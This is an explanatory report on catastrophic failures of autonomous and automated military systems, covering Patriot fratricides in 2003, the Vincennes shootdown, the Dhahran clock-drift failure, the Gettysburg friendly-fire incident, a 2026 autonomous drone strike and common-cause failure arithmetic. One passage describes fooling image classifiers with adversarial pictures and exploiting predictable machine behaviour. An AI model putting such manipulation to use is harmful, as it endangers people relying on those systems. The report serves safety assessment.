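# Catastrophic failures of autonomous military systems and their neglect in advisory studies

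## What autonomous military systems are and which failures count as catastrophic

In a June 2016 study, the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, urged the department to adopt autonomous systems faster. *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*, a short notice on the study from the Federation of American Scientists, remarked in a single sentence that the Board had not considered catastrophic failure modes in any depth. A failure mode is a specific way a system can stop doing what its users intend. The Federation did not say which ones it meant. Whether the Board's omission matters depends on what autonomous military systems are, how they can fail, and which failures count as catastrophic.

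Inventors have worked on autonomous military systems for more than a century. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) begins its history with a light-chasing "electric dog" of 1916, whose inventor promised that it would steer boats and torpedoes to their targets. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), there are growing reports of battlefield weapons that pick their own targets. Like any weapon, such a weapon can hit the wrong target, but it can also keep hitting wrong targets after a person would have stopped, and a thousand copies of it can do so on the same day.

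### Delegating a task to a machine

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a paper by Scharre (2016) for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, defines an autonomous system as one that performs a task on its own once someone has activated it. This definition is broad enough to include a toaster, which is useful because it makes autonomy depend on who decides what rather than on how sophisticated the machine is. A sophisticated machine that stops for approval at every step is less autonomous than a simple one that runs unsupervised.

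People who delegate a task to a machine keep control in two ways. They predict how the machine will behave where they plan to use it and keep it away from places where it would fail, and they step in when the prediction turns out wrong. A more complex machine can handle more situations, but its behavior is harder to predict, even for trained operators.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and the machine carries out the attack. The American HARM missile, which homes in on radar emissions, is an example. Nobody steers it after launch, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view, so a crew has to fire it at a radar they already know or suspect is there.

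Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, which is a single-use drone that circles while it looks for a target. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and it dives into the radar it finds. The launch crew knows roughly where enemy radars are likely to be, but not which one the Harpy will destroy.

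Human-supervised autonomous weapons have an operator who can watch them and stop an engagement. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipboard gun for shooting down missiles, both date from the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Either system is human-supervised when it runs in automatic mode with a crew at the console, though how much a crew can do at that speed is open to doubt.

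Decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions to commanders but do not fire weapons themselves. US Central Command used one, the Maven Smart System, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Horowitz and Kahn argue that such software is not a weapon system because people decide whether to act on a target it proposes and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon.

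Real cases can be hard to classify when a person and software each make part of the targeting decision. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, operators directed the drone to the station, and software on board then seems to have picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers and from specialists who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed the account.

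### The dispute over definitions in 2026

Competing definitions of autonomous weapons differ only in details, but those details determine which weapons are included. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the International Committee of the Red Cross both define the class by the ability to select and attack targets without further human intervention. Sari (2026), in a working paper for the Exeter Centre for International Law, sets several similarly worded definitions side by side.

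A group of government experts in Geneva has spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons which strike indiscriminately or injure needlessly. In 2025 its chair proposed to characterise these weapons as ones that "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will, in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, counted the argument over adding "identify" among the most heated of that week. By December the draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included all three verbs. Each added verb narrows the definition by requiring a weapon to do one more thing. For example, a device that goes off at anything of a certain weight arguably doesn't identify a target, so adding "identify" could exclude it.

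Some delegations also wanted the test to be what a system's makers had designed it for, or its main function. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, the chair said that the group had considered such proposals and not adopted them, and that what matters is what a system can do. On that reading, a Patriot battery counts because it can run automatically, even if its crew rarely uses that mode. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, from a category of targets within which the machine picks. A weapon that picks within a category still falls under the characterisation. That would include a Harpy sent to look for radars, and probably the Zaporizhzhia drone.

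The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes a campaigner who complained that states had diluted the text in the last hours. For the study of failure, the cuts that Human Rights Watch lists matter more than the verbs. After Russia and the United States insisted on changes, the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. The text is not binding. In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

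The terms are also disputed in Washington. According to Horowitz and Kahn, a public break in 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was partly about the difference between the company's term, "fully autonomous weapons", and the Pentagon's, "autonomous weapon systems". In June a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, disclosed a revised targeting doctrine whose drafters foresee AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may well be true, but an assessor can learn little from it about air-defence systems from the 1980s, which select targets by older methods that few people would now call AI.

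The definition of "autonomous" determines which systems get reviewed. If it means that no operator can intervene, a review would cover the Harpy but not a Patriot battery or Maven. The usual definition, the ability to select and engage targets, adds Patriot. Both definitions exclude Maven, although a wrong entry on a list of recommended targets can kill as many people as a wrong choice by a missile. A sensible review of catastrophic failure would start from the harm and work back to whatever software contributed to it, whether or not that software meets a legal definition of autonomy.

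### Malfunction, wrong conditions, operator error and enemy manipulation

An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the operators did not mean to attack, whatever the cause. The cause determines who could have caught the problem beforehand.

Malfunction is the familiar kind of failure, in which a part breaks or a programmer has made a mistake. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 where testing has been rigorous. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines of code. Even at the lowest rate, it would contain about 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

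A system can also work exactly as designed, but in conditions it was not designed for. Scharre imagines an armed autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis. It correctly identifies an enemy radar and destroys it when its commanders did not intend to open fire. Testing the drone against its specification would reveal no fault. The safeguard is to know the system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which testers have shown that it works as intended, and to stay inside it. This is easier for physical conditions, such as temperature or sea state, than for the politics of a crisis.

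Operator error can be hard to separate from design failure, and an incident report that blames only the operator may overlook the designer's part. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misread the situation and stalled it. It crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre partly blames poor interfaces and automation whose workings the crew could not see.

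Enemy manipulation includes breaking into the software, feeding false data to the sensors (spoofing), and exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour. Researchers have shown image classifiers pictures that look to people like static or wavy lines, and the classifiers labelled them as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Operators are unlikely to foresee such mistakes because they would never make them themselves. An enemy can search for these weaknesses and choose when to exploit them, so a clean peacetime record is weak evidence that a system will be reliable in war. Careful buyers therefore employ a red team, an independent group that searches for weaknesses as an adversary would.

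Accidents tend to combine different kinds of causes. In the first seconds of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a leaking seal shut off the pumps, someone had left an emergency valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed.

### Three scales of catastrophe

A catastrophic failure is one that causes mass death, disables a large part of a force, or starts or widens a war.

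A single attack can cause mass death. NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed in a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon is investigating the strike, but whatever its cause, one attack on the wrong building can kill that many people. The threshold for "mass" death is a choice, and an assessor should set it before seeing any test results.

Losses across a force require the same mistake in many places at once, which people seldom make. One soldier may fire on friendly troops, which is fratricide, but thousands of soldiers will not misjudge the same situation in the same way at the same time. Scharre counts this human variety as a safeguard, and identical software lacks it. When many units fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. In armed machines, such a failure could cause mass fratricide or disable all the units at once. On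 their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. The source is a retired general's remark on television, but the example shows how one shared flaw can disable many aircraft without any enemy action.

The remaining scale is war, and between nuclear-armed states the possible use of nuclear weapons. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons refers to a lower threshold for conflicts and to their escalation. Deaths per incident are a poor measure of this danger. The patrol drone that destroys one radar might kill nobody and still start a war, but an assessor who ranks failures by deaths will put it near the bottom, below a far deadlier error that might not change the course of an existing war.

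### Damage potential

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do if it failed, before someone regained control of it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long it takes a person to correct the failure once it starts. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a city street is a more hazardous setting than a closed range. For weapons, damage potential also depends on how fast they engage targets, how much ammunition they carry and how far they can travel. Since copies of a weapon share its flaws, Scharre also calls for adding up the damage potential of all weapons of that type in operation at once.

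He illustrates the idea with four radar-hunting weapons, two of them hypothetical, which could all carry the same sensor and targeting software. Suppose that software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Time and area in which it can search | Wrong targets it could hit before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes, narrow view | One |
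| Harpy loitering munition | Over 2.5 hours, wide area | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Drone that fires only on approval (hypothetical) | Long patrol, wide area | One, if the operator approves it by mistake |
| Drone that fires without approval (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours, possibly thousands of miles | As many as it has missiles |

The flaw is the same in every row, but the amount of damage it can do differs. The probability of failure is a separate quantity. It is the likelihood that the system, in a given environment, behaves in a way its operators did not intend. Better software and more testing lower that probability, but they don't reduce the number of missiles a drone carries. An assessor needs both quantities, as a made-up example shows. One weapon fails once in 100 missions and hits one wrong target when it does, while another fails once in 1,000 missions and hits fifty.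 The second is ten times as reliable, but it hits five times as many wrong targets on average and fifty times as many in a single failure. Scharre grants that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but holds that a fleet of them failing together could still be catastrophic.

The two quantities are not fully independent. Scharre gives the Harpy a higher damage potential than the HARM partly because it has more time and space to search, and so is more likely to find a wrong target. Strictly speaking, this raises the chance of harm and not the amount, because one Harpy can destroy only one thing. Greater total damage is more plausible with a salvo, because the crew may be unable to recall the Harpies it has already launched.

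Supervision lowers damage potential only if the supervisor can act in time. Scharre thinks a steering wheel and a brake might help an attentive person in a slow-moving self-driving car. He calls the ability to grab the wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic an illusion of control, particularly if the person is not paying attention. The same doubt applies to a crew watching a gun that fires faster than people can react. Decision-support systems don't fire weapons, but their damage potential depends similarly on how many faulty recommendations a staff approves before somebody notices. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people slower to notice.

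Damage potential is a good measure of the risk of mass death and of losses across a force, because those harms grow with the number of weapons and the ammunition they carry. It is a poor measure of the risk of starting a war. A single Harpy has about the lowest damage potential of any autonomous weapon in service, yet launching one across a tense border during a crisis could start a war.

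## Failures of one system: attacking the wrong target or missing the right one

An air-defence battery goes through the same steps each time it fires. A sensor detects an object, and software follows it from one radar sweep to the next as a "track". The software or a crew member then classifies the track, for example as an airliner or a missile. Rules of engagement set out which classes the crew may fire at and when. An operator decides whether to fire, and the weapon hits or misses.

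To find out why a weapon attacked the wrong target, an assessor can follow one track through these steps and check what information each step passed to the next. The assessor can also ask, for each step, whether the attack would still have happened if that step alone had gone right. In the best-documented accidents, several steps failed, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the deaths.

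### The British Tornado, March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British inquiry.

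Patriot's radar tracked the Tornado, but the trouble began when its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon like the HARM that homes in on radars. As MIT Technology Review explains, the software shows its conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen. That night the crew saw the icon for an anti-radiation missile, which appeared to be coming straight at the battery. Programmers had based the criteria for this class on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

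A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the mistake. IFF equipment on military aircraft answers a radio challenge with a coded reply. The battery sent the challenge and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled that mode too.

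The crew followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. They had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

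The crew also had little other information. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from the wider air-defence network, regardless of how much the machine decided.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This doesn't contradict the British findings, but it names only the fault on the British aircraft. The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern the Patriot and its crew. Someone who read only the American release would see a reason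 to repair the transponder but not to change the classification criteria.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation, and the speed of automated action, was probably sufficient to cause the shootdown, though other systems might have prevented it. "Sufficient" seems too strong, because a working IFF would have prevented the wrong classification, and the crew had a minute in which they could have held fire before launching the missile. The evidence does establish that the software supplied the wrong classification and that the crew had been taught to believe it.

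### The F-16 and the F/A-18

About two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that the missile destroyed the battery's radar. Nobody was hurt. The Patriot never launched, so any deaths would have resulted from the pilot's mistake. It is less clear why the Patriot locked on. According to *Machine Failing*, Ding's study of how software development contributes to military accidents, pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

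On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence, based on Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made operators at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

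The agreement between the two batteries and the command centre was weak evidence, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software to track the same aircraft, and the centre was relying on information from a battery. Ding also describes a fault that would make it weaker. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed one aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false tracks that resembled the path of a ballistic missile. If that happened here, the fault partly produced the second battery's report, and an operator who asked for confirmation would have received more of the same error.

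Central Command's summary does not explain why anyone mistook an aircraft for a faster missile. It attributes the mistakes to the operators without separating them from what the software showed. It therefore identifies who ordered the launch, but not how much of the misclassification came from the system.

### What the Army already knew about the Patriot

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were fratricides, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. Ding gets 25 per cent by counting 12 engagements, including one involving an F-16 at which no Patriot fired. Both rates look very high, although the errors look rare compared with the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew.

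A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), the body that produced the 2016 study of autonomy, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The full report is secret, but in the public summary the task force called the missile defence a substantial success, because Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles did any damage. It then identified three shortfalls behind the fratricides.

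The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Air-defence systems also shared far less information than commanders tended to assume, which left a battery "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's designers had made it largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The task force wanted repairs to the IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control over firing.

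According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the automated engagement logic sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and the information did not reach crew training or operating procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. An assessor who asked only whether testers had looked for misclassification would have been reassured, without learning that the problem remained.

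The skills needed to catch such an error had also declined. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened crews' awareness of other air traffic. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines more than in judgement. He warns against blaming the operators too much. As engineers added automation over 25 years, the operators' job gradually changed from working the system by hand to supervising it, and nobody worked out whether they could do the new job.

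Giving operators more control may not achieve much on its own. Ding doubts that even experienced crews could have reduced the risk substantially, because the IFF problems left them little time or information with which to overrule the software. The Tornado case only partly supports him, since waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But waiting is dangerous when the icon is right, and a crew needs some independent source of information to tell whether it is. For the assessor, the information an operator would have to justify a veto matters more than whether the operator can veto a launch.

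### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, operating inside Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that automates much of the work of tracking and classifying aircraft and matching weapons to targets.

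As Ding recounts, the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. The altitude readings showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. Only about four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

The sensor had worked, but the failure was in how its data were displayed and interpreted. Investigators and Congress emphasised stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which a crew that expects an attack disregards evidence against one. Later researchers gave more weight to information overload and awkward displays. Aegis did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads, on a scratch pad or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who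 had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued hard for a rate indicator in the 1970s, without success.

Another explanation puts more of the blame on the software. Kristen Dotterway, a Navy captain, reconstructed how the airliner may have lost its track number. It began as track 4474. Aegis may then have merged it with track 4131, a number that another American ship had given the same aircraft, and reused 4474 for a Navy plane that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked for an update on 4474 would have received correct figures for the descending Navy plane instead of the airliner. An alert whenever a track number changed would have guarded against this. A simpler possibility is that someone mistook the falling range to the airliner for its altitude.

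Nobody has settled which explanation is right, but it is established that people decided to fire and that the recorded altitudes contradicted what the crew were saying. The claim that "the data were right" is true but omits that correct data under a reused label can mislead as badly as wrong data.

The official report barely pursued this. By Ding's count, it has 153 pages and mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times, but never mentions RCA. An assessor who relies on accident reports like this will find many operator errors, partly because the investigators looked mostly at operators.

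### The missed Scud at Dhahran, 1991

A defensive weapon can also fail by doing nothing. In the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of the US service members killed in the war. The Register (2004) quotes the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, as finding in 1992 that the Patriot battery there had failed to track the Scud because of a software problem. The tracking calculation became less accurate the longer the system ran.

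The usual technical explanation starts with the clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact finite form, just as one third has none in decimal. The computer had 24 bits for the number, of which 23 held the fraction, and it cut off the rest. The stored value was too small by

0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.000000095.

The computer therefore lost about a tenth of a microsecond at every tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, and

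3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A third of a second is a long time for a Scud. The table assumes that the missile travels at 1,700 metres per second.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Distance the Scud covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 6 metres |
| 8 | 0.027 | 47 metres |
| 20 | 0.069 | 117 metres |
| 100 | 0.343 | 584 metres |

The distance matters because, after a first detection, the software predicts where the object should appear next and searches only a small window around that point. If the window is hundreds of metres off, the radar finds nothing there and the software drops the track.

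The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings. The usual explanation for why the clock's lag did not cancel is that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the code and left the old one in others. The subtraction then mixed an accurate time with a slow one, and the whole 0.34 seconds remained. If both times had come from the same slow clock, subtracting one from the other would have removed nearly all of the lag.

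Of these cases, the machine's role is clearest at Dhahran. The tracking step failed, and the crew had little chance of catching the error because it removed the track they would have had to act on. A correct clock might not have saved the barracks, since the battery would still have had to hit the Scud.

People had an earlier chance to prevent the failure. Ding reports that technical specialists knew about the timing error and had already written a patch. They did not hurry to install it because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it, which would have reset the error to zero. The battery was outside its operating envelope because it had run for too many hours without a restart.

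### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Many of the 2003 problems recurred 21 years later. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet serving as a tanker, just after its crew ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

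According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which quotes the Navy's investigation at length, the ship had identified the tanker as an anti-ship cruise missile. Houthi forces in Yemen had just launched missiles and drones at the carrier group, so the threat was real. Several sources of information that might have corrected the mistake were weak that night:

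- The ship's IFF had been failing on and off during the deployment, and the watch on duty did not know that it was out of action.
- Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
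- The radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble of its own.

The crew also made mistakes, skipping steps that would have prevented the launch and either ignoring or failing to hear calls to cease fire. The *Gettysburg* was in charge of the carrier group's air defence, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's air strikes. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

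The Navy's public statement, which Janes quotes, lists three human failings: a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" for the captain and of cohesion in the group. But an officer who briefed reporters said the fault in how IFF worked with the ship's other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up across the fleet. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in Aegis since the incident.

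The public record establishes that the captain decided to shoot and that a working IFF system would have identified the jets, but TWZ's account does not make clear whether software or a sailor first labelled them as missiles. An assessor can use the case as evidence that failed identification equipment is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliable automated classification is.

### The strike at Zaporizhzhia, 2026

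In the Russian drone strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, no operator seems to have chosen the final target. The drone seems to have missed the propane tanks it was probably aiming at. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish summary of the *New York Times* investigation, says the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded.

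Ukrainian specialists noticed that the drones had no antennas for remote control. This is weak evidence of autonomous targeting because, as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone can fly a pre-programmed route without an antenna. Stronger evidence comes from an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, and experts who examined the code and stored images concluded that the software had been trained to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks.

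Summaries of the investigation differ on where the computers were found. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the module and the readable code were inside the wreckage. Romanian Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* refers to wreckage from this attack and others. Rzeczpospolita says that the reporters saw the modules in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If the readable code came only from those two, the conclusion about the July drone depends on it being the same model with the same software. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings hold, this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

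The engagement was also probably intended. Operators sent the drone to that petrol station, and local officials say that petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks were among the targets of the drones Russia was testing in the area. If so, the software was searching for what its makers had trained it to find, and people chose to attack a civilian site. The visible failure came at the end, when the drone hit a wall. Nobody outside Russia can say whether the cause was poor recognition, poor steering or something else. The strike is fairly good evidence that such weapons are in use, but it shows almost nothing about how often they select the wrong object.

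### Warning signs in tests and logs

People had seen signs of several of these problems before the failures occurred. Testers had seen the Patriot misclassify tracks, exercises had revealed the weak IFF, specialists knew about the clock error at Dhahran, and sailors on the *Gettysburg* had watched their equipment fail for weeks. An assessor should therefore ask for the raw logs as well as the pass rate. Even in a test where nobody fired at friendly aircraft, the software may have labelled several of them as missiles for a few seconds each.

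| Kind of failure | Sign in tests | Sign in logs from service |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | A friendly aircraft carries a hostile label, even briefly | Tracks change class when the flight path changes |
| False track | Tracks appear only when a second radar is running nearby | Missile tracks with no matching launch or impact |
| Failed identification | Known friendly aircraft give no coded reply | An aircraft is silent for a whole mission, or a fault report never reaches the next watch |
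| Misread display | What crews say differs from what the system recorded | Operators do sums by hand, or track numbers change without an alert |
| Timing drift | Errors grow with the hours since restart | Running times exceed the longest test |
| Wrong choice by a weapon without an operator | The software picks look-alike objects | The point of impact is far from the object selected |

These signs appear only if the test includes conditions that can produce them. A General Accounting Office report, published three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown but based on earlier interviews, criticised the sea trials of Aegis. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that one was coming when other aircraft left the range. A crew that knows where and when to expect an attack will rarely mistake an airliner for an attacker. A better trial would include heavy friendly and civilian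 traffic, IFF that is partly switched off without the crew's knowledge, and long periods in which the right decision is not to fire.

The assessor should then trace what happened to each warning. Each should have led to either a correction that testers checked or an instruction that crews practised, but the Patriot's misclassifications led to neither. For a weapon that chooses its own target, the log must also record the image the software used and the object it selected. Ukrainian investigators could reconstruct some of this only because the Russians had left a module unencrypted, and most such drones destroy their records when they explode. Developers can keep the records by transmitting the data during test flights, or by flying the drone with an inert warhead and recovering the computer.

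## Failures that repeat across many systems at once

A worn bolt will probably crash only one drone, but a software mistake is present in every drone that runs the same software, and will crash any of them that meets the same conditions. Nuclear engineers worry about such common-cause failures because a reactor's backup pumps don't help if whatever stops one pump stops them all. A force that buys a thousand identical drones has a similar problem, because it expects most of them to work when a few fail.

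### The arithmetic of shared failure

If each of N drones fails on a given mission with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that all N fail is pᴺ, which shrinks quickly as N grows.

Engineers allow for shared causes by splitting p into two parts. A fraction β of the failures, the "beta factor", comes from causes that take down the whole group. The rest affect one drone at a time. All the drones fail if a shared cause strikes, or if none strikes and every drone happens to fail by itself:

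P(all fail) = βp + (1 − βp) × ((1 − β)p)ᴺ

The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but βp does not depend on N. Adding drones therefore cannot push the chance of total failure below βp.

In a made-up example, each drone fails on 1 mission in 100, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause.

| Drones in the group | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with β = 0.1 | Independence understates the risk by |
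|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 930 | 11 times |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 1,000 | 10¹⁷ times |

If ten such drones fly together every day, all ten will fail together about once every three years. If their failures were independent, the expected wait would be far longer than the age of the universe. An assessor who finds a number like that in a safety case should suspect the assumption of independence before concluding that the drones are that reliable.

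A force can be in serious trouble even if most of its units still work. If 100 of these drones fly a mission and their failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail is about 1 in 13 million. With the shared cause, the chance is still at least 1 in 1,000.

The average number of failures in a group of 100 drones is practically the same, at one per mission, whether or not the failures share a cause. Shared causes concentrate the failures in fewer missions, which a study that reports only average losses cannot detect.

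Making each drone more reliable may not help either. Suppose engineers fix most of the worn bolts and loose connectors but leave the software as it was, so that a drone fails on 1 mission in 500 instead of 1 in 100. Shared failures now make up half of the total instead of a tenth, so β has risen from 0.1 to 0.5. The probability of losing the whole group, βp, is still 1 in 1,000, even though each drone fails one-fifth as often.

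β is hard to estimate. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default way to model shared failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems. Engineers often estimate it by scoring a checklist of design and operating practices, so the result is closer to expert judgement than to measurement. A single β for a whole weapon also hides large differences between causes, since β may be close to zero for worn bolts but close to one for a software fault in drones that all meet the same conditions.

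Testers can look for dependence by running two units side by side. If p is 1 in 100 and failures are independent, both units should fail together in about 1 in 10,000 paired trials. Two joint failures in the first 1,000 trials would be strong evidence against independence, because independent units would produce that result in only about 1 in 200 such tests. But paired trials can't show how often larger groups fail at once. *Per-State Signatures* compares several models that have the same β for any two components but differ in how often larger groups fail together.

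### The F-22s at the date line

In February 2007, a group of F-22 fighters left Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii for Okinawa. Scharre writes that eight of them lost all their onboard computer systems. Reports from the time are less dramatic. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that a fault crippled navigation and hindered communications on six jets as they crossed the International Date Line. Several pilots restarted the system without success, and the jets returned to Hawaii with tankers to refuel them on the way.

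The sources disagree on the details. FlightGlobal counted 12 aircraft. When it asked the Air Force about rumours of a date-line problem, the Air Force confirmed a fault in the navigation software but declined to say more. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an Air Force press release, also confirms the software problem and the return to Hickam. The date line is still the most likely explanation. Whatever the exact number of aircraft, the fault hit a whole group of advanced fighters on the same flight with no enemy involved.

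The Air Force said it was fixing roughly 87 jets, of which perhaps one in ten had turned back over the Pacific. Every jet had the fault, but only crossing the date line triggered it. The beta-factor formula doesn't account for this, because it treats a shared cause as disabling every unit. A fault that depends on local conditions, such as the angle of the sun on a target, may affect a few units at a time, while one that depends on the date, an update or a satellite signal can affect the whole fleet within minutes.

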